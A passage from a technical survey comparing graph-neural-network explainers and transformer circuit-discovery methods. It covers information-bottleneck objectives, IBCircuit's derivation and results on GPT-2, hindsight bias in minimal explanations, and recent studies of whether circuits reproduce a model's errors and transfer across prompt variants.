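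GraphMask and Edge Pruning are the most similar methods across the two fields. They differ mainly in how they score edges, which depends on whether the edges change between inputs. Different molecules have different bonds, so an explainer trained on many molecules needs a network that can score bonds that weren't in its training data. A transformer has the same edges on every prompt, so Edge Pruning can learn one number per edge and still train on 100,000 prompts.

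The papers suggest that the two fields drew on common sources more than on each other. Bhaskar and colleagues credit their gates to Louizos and colleagues' work on pruning and to CoFi Pruning, a method for making language models smaller. Their review of related work covers circuits and pruning but not GNN explainers. Schlichtkrull and colleagues base GraphMask's gates on the same work by Louizos and colleagues. They describe PGExplainer as concurrent with GraphMask, which suggests that the two were developed independently. ACDC automates the manual patching experiments of earlier circuit research, and EAP speeds them up, so neither needed to draw on the graph field.

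Some researchers have also worked on both graph networks and transformers. Before Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov developed GraphMask, they had worked with Aziz on a method that uses similar gates to find which input tokens a transformer needs. De Cao and Titov later published another masking method for language models with other colleagues. Yu and colleagues cite that method as a source for both DiscoGP's gates and its completeness test. The clearest case of direct borrowing came only in 2026, when Tan and colleagues adapted PGExplainer to transformers.

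## Information-bottleneck objectives

Most of the mask methods above penalise the number or total weight of open gates, so they treat every edge alike, however much information it carries. Another family penalises the amount of information that gets through. These methods build on the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed around 2000 as a principle for compressing data. Researchers began using it to select subgraphs in 2020 and circuits in 2025.

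### Prediction against compression

Let $D$ be an input, such as a graph or a sentence, and $Y$ something to predict from it. The bottleneck $Z$ is a compressed version of $D$, usually with some randomness. The principle is to choose $Z$ so as to minimise

$$-I(Y;Z) + \beta\, I(D;Z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards $Z$ for predicting $Y$. The second penalises whatever $Z$ retains of $D$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Li and Eisner (2019), in *Specializing Word Embeddings (for Parsing) by Information Bottleneck*, used this objective to compress word vectors for a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The parser may only need to know that a word is an adjective, but for a verb it may also need to know whether the verb takes an object.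 A limit on average information allows for this difference, while a fixed vector size does not.

Neither term is practical to compute exactly, because both depend on how $Z$ behaves over all possible inputs. Li and Eisner therefore use two bounds:

$$I(Y;Z) \ge H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\,[\log q(Y \mid Z)] \qquad\quad I(D;Z) \le \mathbb{E}_D\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(Z \mid D)\,\|\,r(Z)\big)$$

$q$ is any model that predicts $Y$ from $Z$, and $r$ is any guess at the overall distribution of $Z$. Both bounds hold for every choice of $q$ and $r$. The first is too low by the average divergence between the true probabilities of $Y$ given $Z$ and those of $q$. The second is too high by the divergence between the true distribution of $Z$ and $r$. Together the bounds turn the principle into a prediction loss plus a penalty, which gradient descent can minimise.

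### Subgraphs as bottlenecks

In *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2020) required the bottleneck to be a subgraph of the input. This has an advantage over a size limit because relevant subgraphs differ in size. For example, the chemical groups that make a molecule insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to groups with ten carbon atoms.

Yu, Xu and colleagues use a GNN to give each node a probability of belonging to the subgraph, and a classifier to predict the label from the selected nodes. They could not find a reasonable $r$ for the compression term, because $r$ would have to be a distribution over graph fragments. They therefore train a second network to estimate the mutual information, and retrain it for several steps before each update of the subgraph. This estimate approaches the true value from below, so making it small doesn't guarantee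 that the mutual information is small. Training was also unstable, so they added a loss that encourages neighbouring nodes to be selected or rejected together.

*Improving Subgraph Recognition with Variational Graph Information Bottleneck* (Yu, Cao and He, 2021) replaces the estimator with noise. The method, VGIB, mixes Gaussian noise into the node vectors, learns how much of each node to preserve, and pools the noisy vectors into one vector for the whole graph. Because the noise is Gaussian, the upper bound has an explicit formula, and training runs more than ten times faster. However, the formula limits the information in the pooled vector, and pooling can discard information still present in the noisy graph. Yu, Cao and He assume that pooling loses nothing but acknowledge that this is false. A small penalty therefore doesn't strictly limit how much of the input the noisy graph retains.

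In *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, Miao, Liu and Li (2022) put the randomness on the edges. Their method, GSAT, computes a probability $p$ for each edge, keeps the edge with that probability on each training pass, and charges each edge the penalty

$$(1-p)\,\log\frac{1-p}{1-r} \;+\; p\,\log\frac{p}{r}$$

where $r$ is now a fixed number, 0.7 by default. This is very different from a size penalty. An edge that is present 70% of the time costs nothing, one that is always present costs 0.36, and one that is always absent costs 1.20. Irrelevant edges therefore stay random instead of disappearing, and the explanation consists of the edges whose probability training has pushed close to 1.

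GSAT ranked the true explanation edges above other edges 98.7% of the time on a synthetic dataset and 99.6% of the time on mutagenic molecules. GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask all scored between 60% and 63% on the molecules, where guessing would give 50%. The method of Yu, Xu and colleagues scored 91% on the molecules but only 51% on graphs made from images of digits. Miao and colleagues found that removing the randomness from GSAT reduced its performance more than removing the penalty did.

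GSAT trains its predictor together with its edge selector, whereas the other three explainers work with a finished model, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. Miao and colleagues consider working with a finished model a weakness. On the molecules, PGExplainer and GraphMask found good explanations in the first 5 to 10 passes through the data, then got worse as their loss continued to fall. But joint training changes the model, and GNNs that select their own evidence can also make misleading selections. Because it changes the model, joint training is better suited to a chemist who wants to know what makes molecules mutagenic than to circuit researchers, who want to know how an existing model works and so have to keep its weights fixed.

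### Subgraphs that only encode the label

The exact bottleneck objective has a flaw that better estimates cannot fix. *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Shirani and Luo, 2023) proves that whenever the label depends on the graph only through some function $h(G)$, one of the best solutions is a subgraph that reveals $h(G)$ and nothing else about the graph. An explainer could output an arbitrarily chosen kind of edge for every mutagenic molecule and a different kind for every harmless one. These edges would predict the label perfectly and retain very little of the input, but they would not explain the prediction.

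Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, had found the same weakness in the general principle. If $Y$ is a function of the input, no bottleneck can score better than an exact copy of $Y$, for any $\beta$ from 0 to 1. At $\beta = 1$, an empty bottleneck scores equally well, and so does one that copies $Y$ some of the time and is otherwise blank. Varying $\beta$ therefore doesn't produce a gradual trade-off between prediction and compression. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that this remains approximately true when $Y$ is almost a function of the input.

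Miao and colleagues prove a more encouraging theorem. If a subgraph $G_S^*$ determines the label through an invertible function, perhaps with some independent noise, then $G_S^*$ maximises the bottleneck objective for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Because the function is invertible, the label must also determine the subgraph. That fails for mutagenic molecules, since the label doesn't reveal whether a molecule contains NO₂, NH₂ or both. A noisy label doesn't identify the subgraph either. Even where the theorem applies, $G_S^*$ may not be the only maximiser, because any other subgraph that corresponds one-to-one with the label gets the same score, including the arbitrary edges in the example above.

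Huang and colleagues propose judging a subgraph by the explained model's prediction from it, instead of by how well the best possible predictor could do. An arbitrary edge then fails as an explanation unless the model responds to it. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer already work this way. Their designers adopted the approach as a computational shortcut, but in this respect it is better than the original objective. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes the shortcut as the usual way to estimate the prediction term. The drawback is that the score now depends on the model's output on fragments unlike anything in its training data.

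### IBCircuit

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, apply the bottleneck to transformers. The computation graph $\mathcal{G}$ of the language model takes the place of the input, and the circuit $\mathcal{C}$ takes the place of the bottleneck:

$$-I(Y;\mathcal{C}) + \beta\, I(\mathcal{G};\mathcal{C})$$

Here $Y$ is the intact model's own output on the prompts of a task, which need not be the right answer. To limit what a component contributes, Bian and colleagues mix its output $h_i$ with noise:

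$$\hat h_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1-\lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

The gate $\lambda_i$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. The mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ of the noise are those of the component's own output over a batch of prompts. In the node version, only attention heads have gates. In the edge version, each path from an earlier component $j$ to a later input $i$ has its own gate, and the input becomes

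$$\hat h_i = \sum_j \big[\lambda_{ji} h_j + (1-\lambda_{ji})\,\epsilon_j\big]$$

This formula is almost the same as Edge Pruning's, but it uses noise where Edge Pruning uses the corrupted prompt. With ordinary soft masks, later layers can still read a message after the mask has scaled it down. IBCircuit addresses this weakness by increasing the noise as the message shrinks. At a gate of 0.16, the message is about a fifth as strong as the noise.

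For the prediction term, Bian and colleagues use the noisy model itself as the predictor $q$. If $y_i$ is the intact model's next-token distribution on prompt $i$ and $y_i^{\mathcal{C}}$ is the noisy model's, the first bound becomes

$$I(Y;\mathcal{C}) \ge H(Y) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(y_i \,\|\, y_i^{\mathcal{C}}\big) + H(y_i)\Big]$$

The entropies don't depend on the circuit, so all that remains is to minimise the divergence between the two outputs. (The published version leaves out $H(Y)$. Its right-hand side can then never be positive, so the inequality holds for every circuit and provides no information. Training is unaffected, because $H(Y)$ is a constant.)

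This choice also protects IBCircuit from the flaw that Huang and colleagues found. The loss depends on what the language model does with the noisy signals, and IBCircuit uses the same gates for every prompt, so the gates can't reveal the answer to any particular prompt.

The second bound is the divergence between the distribution of the noisy outputs and a prior $p(\mathcal{C})$, which Bian and colleagues set to the distribution of pure noise. After training, they keep the $k$ components with the largest $\lambda$, where the user chooses $k$. *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* proposes a less arbitrary cutoff that combines a single threshold on each edge's marginal contribution with a statistical test that limits false inclusions.

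### The cost of opening a gate

Let $z_i = (h_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$ be the distance of a component's output from its mean, in standard deviations. For a single gate, the divergence between the noisy output and pure noise is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\lambda_i^2 z_i^2 - \lambda_i(2-\lambda_i)\big] - \log(1-\lambda_i)$$

Bian and colleagues derive an equivalent formula correctly in their appendix. The divergence is 0 when the gate is closed and grows without limit as the gate opens fully. But the total that they give in the main text is

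$$-\frac{\log A}{n} + \frac{A^2 + B^2 - 1}{2n}, \qquad A = -\sum_{i=1}^n (1-\lambda_i), \qquad B = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\lambda_i(h_i-\mu_i)}{\sigma_i}$$

Every $\lambda_i$ is less than 1, so $A$ is negative and its logarithm is undefined. The corresponding formula in VGIB uses $A = \sum_i (1-\lambda_i)^2$, which is positive. The logarithm of a sum makes sense there because VGIB adds all the nodes into one vector, whose noise has a single variance. IBCircuit has $n$ separate outputs, so the correct formula is a sum of logarithms. The mistake probably arose from adapting VGIB's formula to IBCircuit.

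Dropping the minus sign from $A$ doesn't fix the formula. If all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small carry pure noise, the penalty should be 0, but the formula gives about 72. The terms in $A$ also shrink as the gates open, whereas a penalty that encourages compression should grow. In Bian and colleagues' experiments, however, a larger weight on the penalty led to smaller gate values, so their program presumably computes something closer to the correct sum.

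The correct version has a less obvious consequence. Since $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the component's own output, $z_i^2$ averages 1 over the batch. The average cost of a gate, for each number in the output vector, is then

$$-\log(1-\lambda_i) - \lambda_i(1-\lambda_i)$$

which is 0.44 at $\lambda_i = 0.5$ and 2.21 at $\lambda_i = 0.9$. This cost is the same for every head. A head that carries the name "Mary" costs as much to keep as one whose output varies for reasons unrelated to the task, and only the prediction term can tell them apart. So although the penalty comes from information theory, in practice it is a size penalty with an unusual shape.

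### Results on GPT-2

Bian and colleagues tested IBCircuit on IOI and on Greater-Than, a task with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 41. They compared the node version with ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and attribution patching (the node form of EAP), and the edge version with ACDC and EAP.

On IOI, the node version of IBCircuit came closest to recovering the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand, and its small circuits had the largest logit differences. With more than 90 heads, its logit difference was smaller than the other methods', though still around 4. On Greater-Than, ACDC recovered the known heads better and also gave better circuits when few heads remained. IBCircuit matched it only above 70 heads. Bian and colleagues suggest that Greater-Than is harder for their method because many different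 continuations are correct.

With gates on edges, IBCircuit beat ACDC and EAP on both tasks. Bian and colleagues also ran the edge version on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 2.2 million edges. On IOI, IBCircuit had a better logit difference than EAP for circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges. They included EAP-IG in this comparison but don't report an advantage over it.

Bian and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method. On IOI, removing the compression term made the recovery of known heads only slightly worse, while removing the prediction term made it much worse, as expected if the compression term treats all heads alike. The form of the compression term still matters. On Greater-Than, replacing it with Subnetwork Probing's penalty on the expected number of open gates made the circuits much worse, except those with fewer than 20 heads.

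Bian and colleagues also tested a variant that replaces the noise gates with hard concrete gates, like those of GraphMask and Edge Pruning. On Greater-Than, this variant did better than IBCircuit below about 45 heads, as measured by the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. They give this range little weight because every method's output there is far from the intact model's. But 45 heads is almost a third of the model, and the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand has only 26, so someone looking for a circuit small enough to understand will probably be working in this range. One possible reason the variant does better there is that hard concrete gates often close fully during training, so training includes runs with a component's signal removed, whereas a noise gate always lets a little through.

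### What the bound guarantees

Bian and colleagues support their objective with an inequality whose proof follows Yu, Cao and He. Let $\mathcal{G}_s$ be any part of the computation that is statistically independent of the output $Y$, and let $\hat{\mathcal{G}}$ be the noisy model. Then

$$I(\mathcal{G}_s;\mathcal{C}) \le I(\mathcal{G};\hat{\mathcal{G}}) - I(Y;\hat{\mathcal{G}})$$

The noisy model's information about $\mathcal{G}$ includes its information about $Y$ and its information about $\mathcal{G}_s$, which don't overlap because $Y$ and $\mathcal{G}_s$ are independent. Its information about $\mathcal{G}_s$ is therefore at most its information about $\mathcal{G}$ minus its information about $Y$. This difference, the right-hand side, is the bottleneck objective with $\beta = 1$, so a low loss means that the circuit contains little irrelevant information.

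This guarantee limits what a circuit may contain but does not require it to contain anything. A model full of noise makes the right-hand side 0, its minimum. This is the same tie at $\beta = 1$ between an empty bottleneck and a perfect one that Kolchinsky and colleagues described. The guarantee also covers only activity that is independent of the output, so it does not exclude a head whose activity is correlated with the answer but which the model never uses to produce it. This can happen because all the heads in a transformer process the same prompt.

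The value of $\beta$ also matters. Bian and colleagues set it to 1 for nodes, as the proof requires. They used values from 0.01 to 1 for edges, but below 1 the objective is no longer an upper bound on irrelevant information. Raising $\beta$ gave smaller gate values and a larger divergence from the model. The exact objective doesn't provide this gradual trade-off when $Y$ is a function of the input, so the trade-off must come from the particular form of the gates and the penalty. A chosen $\beta$ therefore doesn't correspond to any natural degree of compression.

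Bian and colleagues' argument has another gap, in the step that extends the bound from the noisy model to the final circuit $\mathcal{C}$. This step requires that one could reconstruct the circuit from the noisy model, but they argue the reverse, that one could reconstruct the noisy model from the circuit and the noisy remainder. The required condition holds if the circuit's components keep their noise. But the final circuit runs them at full strength, so a component whose gate was 0.6 in training now passes on everything it computes, including information that the noise hid.

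The Gaussian prior also introduces a distortion because it treats the components as independent, although later heads in a transformer depend on the outputs of earlier ones. If two heads carry the same information, true mutual information would count it once, but the penalty counts it twice. The objective therefore favors dropping one of the heads even if the model relies on both.

### Noise instead of corrupted prompts

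Bian and colleagues say IBCircuit has the advantage of needing no hand-made corrupted prompts. But the user still has to choose a replacement, because the noise takes its mean and variance from a batch of prompts that the user selects. If the batch consists of IOI prompts, the noise preserves the clue that a name repeats. A head that only signals this repetition could then drop out of the circuit without affecting the output. Wang and colleagues took their averages from other prompts to avoid preserving this clue.

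Using noise also changes which components belong in the circuit. A corrupted prompt that differs only in its names isolates the components that deal with names. Noise disturbs everything that varies from prompt to prompt, so the circuit also has to include heads that affect the next-token probabilities in other ways, such as by carrying information about the place or object in the sentence. A mean and a variance also don't capture correlations between the numbers in a head's output, so later components may receive inputs that never normally occur.

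Bian and colleagues still use corrupted prompts to evaluate their circuits. They replace the removed components' activations with ones from IOI prompts with arbitrary names, or from Greater-Than prompts whose starting year ends in "01". This makes the good IOI results more convincing in one respect, because circuits chosen with one replacement also work with another. But the evaluation depends on hand-made prompts as much as ACDC's does.

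Even with an ideal replacement, a compressed circuit that predicts the output well may not be the one the model uses. Suppose that in IOI, with noise in place of the ordinary Name Movers, a single Backup Name Mover Head could restore the output as well as two Name Movers do. IBCircuit would then favor the backup head because one open gate incurs a smaller penalty than two, although the intact model relies on the Name Movers.

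## Subgraphs that reach the same answer with less evidence

The backup head example is hypothetical, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues measured the same kind of failure in GNNs, on a task where the correct explanation is clear. In this failure, called hindsight bias, a small subgraph gives the known prediction even though the model relied on more than that subgraph. GraphMask guards against it by restricting its inputs.

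### Counting coloured edges

The task uses star-shaped graphs in which 6 to 12 outer nodes each have one edge to a central node. Every edge has a colour, and a query names two colours, such as black and blue. A one-layer GNN is trained to determine whether there are more black edges than blue ones, and after training it classifies every graph correctly. To do this it has to count both colours, so the correct explanation consists of all the black and blue edges and no others.

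Suppose a GNN decides whether a graph has more black edges than blue ones. If a graph has five black edges and three blue ones, a single black edge gives the same answer as the whole graph, since one is more than zero. If black edges don't outnumber blue ones, an explainer can remove every edge without changing the answer, since zero isn't more than zero. Looking for the smallest sufficient subgraph therefore never reveals that the GNN counts edges.

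Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared six methods on this task. In the table, precision is the share of kept edges that belong to the correct explanation, recall is the share of the correct explanation that the method keeps, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | How it chooses edges | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | Separate search for each graph | 100.0% | 16.7% | 28.6% |
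| GNNExplainer | Separate soft mask for each graph | 100.0% | 16.8% | 28.7% |
| GraphMask, non-amortised | Separate random gates for each graph | 96.7% | 26.2% | 41.2% |
| Information bottleneck | One rule for all graphs, with noise gates | 55.3% | 51.5% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients on each graph | 88.3% | 93.5% | 90.8% |
| GraphMask, amortised | One rule for all graphs, with hard concrete gates | 98.8% | 100.0% | 99.4% |

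Erasure search removes as many edges as it can without changing the prediction. It finds the optimal solution to this objective but recovers only about one in six relevant edges. The problem is the objective, so a better optimiser for GNNExplainer wouldn't help. Integrated gradients does much better because it doesn't look for a minimal subgraph. But its scores vary with the number of edges, so no single cutoff separates relevant from irrelevant edges on every graph.

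The same contrast appears in the question-answering GNN. Without amortisation, GraphMask placed 91.0% of the edges it kept in the top layer and 0.4% in the bottom one. GNNExplainer gave the bottom layer 4.3% of the total importance. Yet removing the bottom layer damages this GNN far more than removing any other, and amortised GraphMask placed about half of the edges it kept there. The methods that work on one input at a time probably favour the top layer because a few late messages are enough to produce an answer the explainer already has.

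The same problem can arise when an explainer masks a transformer's input tokens. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, studied a BERT model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. One question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage mentions Stanford University, another university and two hotels. Erasure search keeps little besides the answer and discards even the question. BERT selects the answer when the passage contains little else, but this doesn't show that BERT ignores the question when it has the full text.

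### One rule, without access to the outcome

GraphMask guards against hindsight bias in two ways. It uses one small network to set the gates for every graph, so the network has to learn a general rule. It also gives this network only an edge's message and the vectors of the two nodes it connects, with nothing from later layers or the prediction.

The star graphs show why this works. All the outer nodes start with the same vector, which encodes the query, and the message on an edge depends only on that vector and the edge's colour. Black edges in the same graph therefore carry identical messages, so the rule can't keep one and drop the other four. Dropping all the blue edges does no harm when the answer is "yes", but on a graph with two black edges and four blue ones, the GNN would then receive only black edges and wrongly answer "yes". Training includes graphs of both kinds, so the rule has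 to keep both colours.

The two safeguards depend on each other. A shared rule with access to the prediction could learn to drop the blue edges when the answer is "yes" and drop everything when it is "no". PGExplainer is vulnerable to this because its scoring network takes final-layer vectors as input. Without a shared rule, the explainer adjusts each gate directly until the output matches, so restricting what a rule may use has no effect.

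Even together, the safeguards aren't always enough. Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave the information-bottleneck method a shared rule with the same restricted inputs, and it still found only about half of the relevant edges. The method's noise gates are very similar to IBCircuit's, so the same failure could occur when finding circuits, although the comparison doesn't show which part of the design caused it.

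De Cao and colleagues used the second safeguard to find the layer by which a model's hidden states show which inputs matter. Their rule reads those states only up to a chosen layer. In a version of the counting task where the query asks whether there are more 8s than 1s, a rule that reads only the initial vectors keeps every digit. A rule that also reads the next layer, which combines each digit with the query, keeps only the 8s and 1s. In the Broncos example, the rule needs 13 to 16 of BERT's 24 layers before it drops one of the hotels. When De Cao and colleagues instead fitted the mask to one input at a time, it resembled the result of erasure search.

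### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

A circuit has the same fault if it reaches the model's answer without some of the computation that the answer depended on. This is hard to detect when the model is right, because the circuit and the full model give the same answer. The model's mistakes are more informative, because if something in a sentence led the model to the wrong name, a circuit that leaves out this influence will give the right name instead.

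Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, used mistakes in this way. They had GPT-2 small choose between the two names in 100,000 IOI prompts, and it chose wrongly on 884. They then measured how often each circuit chose the same name as the model, separately for the prompts that the model got right and wrong. They also computed normalised faithfulness,

$$F = \frac{\bar m_C - \bar m_\varnothing}{\bar m_M - \bar m_\varnothing}$$

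where $\bar m$ is the average logit difference for the circuit $C$, the full model $M$, or an empty circuit $\varnothing$. A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same average as the model. The table gives the results under mean ablation. Its last column covers only right answers that were as close as the errors.

| Circuit | Size | Normalised faithfulness | Agreement when the model is wrong | Agreement when the model is right | The same, for close answers |
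|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traced by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 15.2% | 99.5% | 94.9% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 11.8% | 97.3% | 91.1% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 41.7% | 99.1% | 81.9% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 11.4% | 98.3% | 93.0% |

Picking a name at random would reproduce half of the model's errors. The three smaller circuits reproduce only 11% to 15%, so they systematically correct the model's mistakes. EAP-IG's circuit reproduces more, but it contains a fifth of the model's edges.

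The gap may arise because the model tends to prefer its wrong answers only slightly, so any small disturbance can reverse them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers for which the model's preference was equally strong, to within 0.1 logits. They found matches for 805 of the 884 errors. The last column shows that the circuits still reproduced most of the matched correct answers, while agreement on the errors hardly changed. Weak preferences therefore explain part of the gap for EAP-IG and very little of it for the others.

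A normalised faithfulness above 1 means that the circuit separates the two names more strongly than the model does on average, not that it is more accurate. Edge Pruning's circuit scores 1.486, but the agreement figures imply that it picks the right name on about 98.2% of prompts, compared with 99.1% for the model. Only the circuit traced by hand is right slightly more often than the model, at about 99.4%, and its score is below 1. The score also depends on the type of ablation. With resampling, Edge Pruning's circuit scores an almost perfect 1.002 but reproduces only 17.6% of the model's errors.

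A circuit can outperform its model on some prompts because the model may contain computations that work against the right answer. *Failure by Interference*, a 2025 study of how language models balance parentheses, attributes their errors to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. A circuit that contains only the sound mechanisms would make fewer errors than the model, but it couldn't explain the errors that the faulty mechanisms cause.

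Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, propose a score that treats a circuit exceeding the model as a failure. The score is 1 when the circuit's result matches the model's, and it falls to a minimum of 0 as the circuit's result moves away in either direction. In one example, the model slightly preferred the wrong options on a multiple-choice question, while the circuit preferred the right one. The usual normalised score was 2.15, and the new score was 0.

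### Why circuits miss the errors

ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning were all set up to match the model's full output distribution in these experiments, so the gap doesn't come from rewarding right answers. A more likely cause is the choice of prompts. Errors made up only about 1% of the prompts that Zhang and colleagues used to find the circuits, so a circuit could ignore them and still match the model almost as well. The star graphs would have the same problem if black edges outnumbered blue ones in 99% of them, because even a shared rule could then drop the blue edges and nearly always preserve the answer.

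Rarity is only part of the explanation. When Gemma-2 2B, a small language model from Google, was tested on the science questions in the ARC-Challenge benchmark, errors made up 38.4% of the prompts used to find its circuit. With 1% of the edges, the circuit reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. On IOI, when errors were given enough weight to account for half of the total loss, ACDC's circuit reproduced 37.0% of them instead of 9.3%, but its agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Using a set of 500 errors and 500 right answers raised agreement on errors to 44.2%, with a similar drop on right answers.

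In some settings, the gap between agreement on right answers and agreement on errors disappears. Zhang and colleagues also tested a four-layer model that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation and is wrong on 35% of prompts. Under mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit with 500 edges reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers. With learned replacement constants, the gap returned at 29.9 percentage points. For Llama-3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, a circuit with 2% of the edges agreed with the model on 80.0% of right answers overall, but on only 46.7% of those the model chose by a narrow margin, compared with 54.9% of errors. So in that case, the original gap arose because the circuit poorly reproduces all narrow-margin answers, right or wrong.

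A small gap isn't always good, either. The hand-traced circuit for the Python task has a gap of 8.2 points under resampling, compared with 41.3 under mean ablation, mostly because it reproduces fewer right answers under resampling (47.2% instead of 77.1%).

### Restoring the missing computation

If a circuit fails to reproduce a model's errors because it lacks the computations behind them, adding those computations should make it reproduce the errors. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the IOI circuit traced by hand. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular token position. The search rewarded agreement on errors and penalised larger circuits and any fall of more than half a percentage point in agreement on right answers. It selected 63 additions, more than twice the number of heads in the original circuit.

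On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, the additions raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on right answers fell by 0.41 percentage points, from 99.34% to 98.93%. The larger circuit therefore matched the model on 137 more errors and 106 fewer right answers. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the search was meant to allow.

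Two controls suggest that the search found specific computations. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, so added size explains only some of the improvement. Shifting every output towards the repeated name, which is always the wrong answer, can also reproduce more errors. But when this shift was applied to the original circuit and set to remove as many right answers as the 63 additions did, the circuit reproduced only 20.4% of the errors.

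Part of the missing influence comes from the object word, which the standard account of IOI ignores. In the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the object is "bone", and the model wrongly prefers "Courtney". Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads took from the object word with information from "snack", and left the rest of the computation on the original prompt. This restored the right name for 107 of the 137 newly matched errors. In 68 of those cases, the correction disappeared when they held the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs fixed. So the object can change the signal that normally steers the Name Movers away from the repeated name.

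A second route involves five first-layer heads that change how later heads retrieve the right name. Transferring this change alone to the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Neither route is part of the simple account, in which the model finds the repeated name and copies the other one.

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain how GPT-2 small succeeds at IOI, so their circuit can be a reasonable account of the main algorithm without explaining the model's failures. This argument is weaker for methods designed to match everything the model outputs. It also doesn't help someone who wants to use a circuit to diagnose a mistake, because a circuit that gives the right answer can't show what went wrong. Reproducing errors is still only a partial test, since a circuit could produce the same wrong name for a different reason.

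### Circuits found on one kind of prompt

The choice of prompts can also narrow a circuit when the model's answers are right. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter of the prompts. One IOI variant, for example, has three people instead of two. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant on 600 prompts, then tested it on the other variants of the same kind. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

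Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In 43 pairs, the circuit found on each variant also worked on the other. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. Faithfulness fell most in entity binding, where a prompt lists which object is in each box and the model has to name the object in one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first listed object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

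The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. All nine pairs from sequence completion, the task of continuing a repeated pattern, transferred in both directions. For IOI, 3 of 21 pairs transferred in both directions, 14 in one and 4 in neither.

A failure to transfer doesn't prove hindsight bias, in which the explanation is incomplete even for the inputs used to find it. The model may instead use fewer components on the easier variant, in which case the smaller circuit is a complete explanation of that variant. In Llama-3.1 8B, for instance, a circuit for sums of three numbers also works for sums of two, but a circuit for sums of two doesn't work for sums of three. It would therefore be a mistake to present the circuit for two numbers as the model's mechanism for addition.

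### Fitting one circuit to many prompts

Circuits may be less prone to hindsight bias than explanations fitted to a single input, because most circuit methods fit one mask to hundreds or thousands of prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, provide evidence that using many prompts helps. They define unfaithfulness as the distance of the normalised score from its ideal value of 1. For one prompt about subject–verb agreement, a circuit with 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, but a larger circuit for the same prompt had an unfaithfulness of about 80. Wu and colleagues explain that a small circuit can compute a very different function from the model and still happen to agree with it on one prompt, but is much less likely to do so on many.

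The score of 80 overstates the problem. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores mostly occur when the model itself barely distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one, because calculating the score then means dividing by a number close to zero. But explanations of single prompts can also fail in a more meaningful way. In one test, they applied a circuit found on one sentence to another sentence, and the circuit favoured a singular verb where the model favoured a plural one.

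Wu and Barez look for a circuit for a single prompt, which makes their method, Best-of-N, the closest transformer counterpart to GNNExplainer. It finds one circuit from the prompt itself and others from paraphrases, then keeps whichever best reproduces the model's result on the original prompt. On multiple-choice exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of the edges of Llama-3.2-1B averaged a score of about 0.6, while EAP-IG applied to the prompt alone needed about half of the edges. Choosing among candidates by how well they match a known output can introduce hindsight bias.

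Wu and Barez checked whether their circuits matched by coincidence. For one IOI prompt, they compared the circuits from the prompt and its alternatives with a circuit averaged over 1,000 prompts. Each had about 500 edges, and 66 edges appeared in all of them. This overlap suggests a common core, but the test covers only one prompt and leaves most of each circuit unexplained. They found stronger evidence using sentences in which GPT-2 small showed gender bias. Removing gender-related features found through the best-scoring circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for the worst-scoring ones, so higher-scoring circuits seem to contain parts of the model that matter more.

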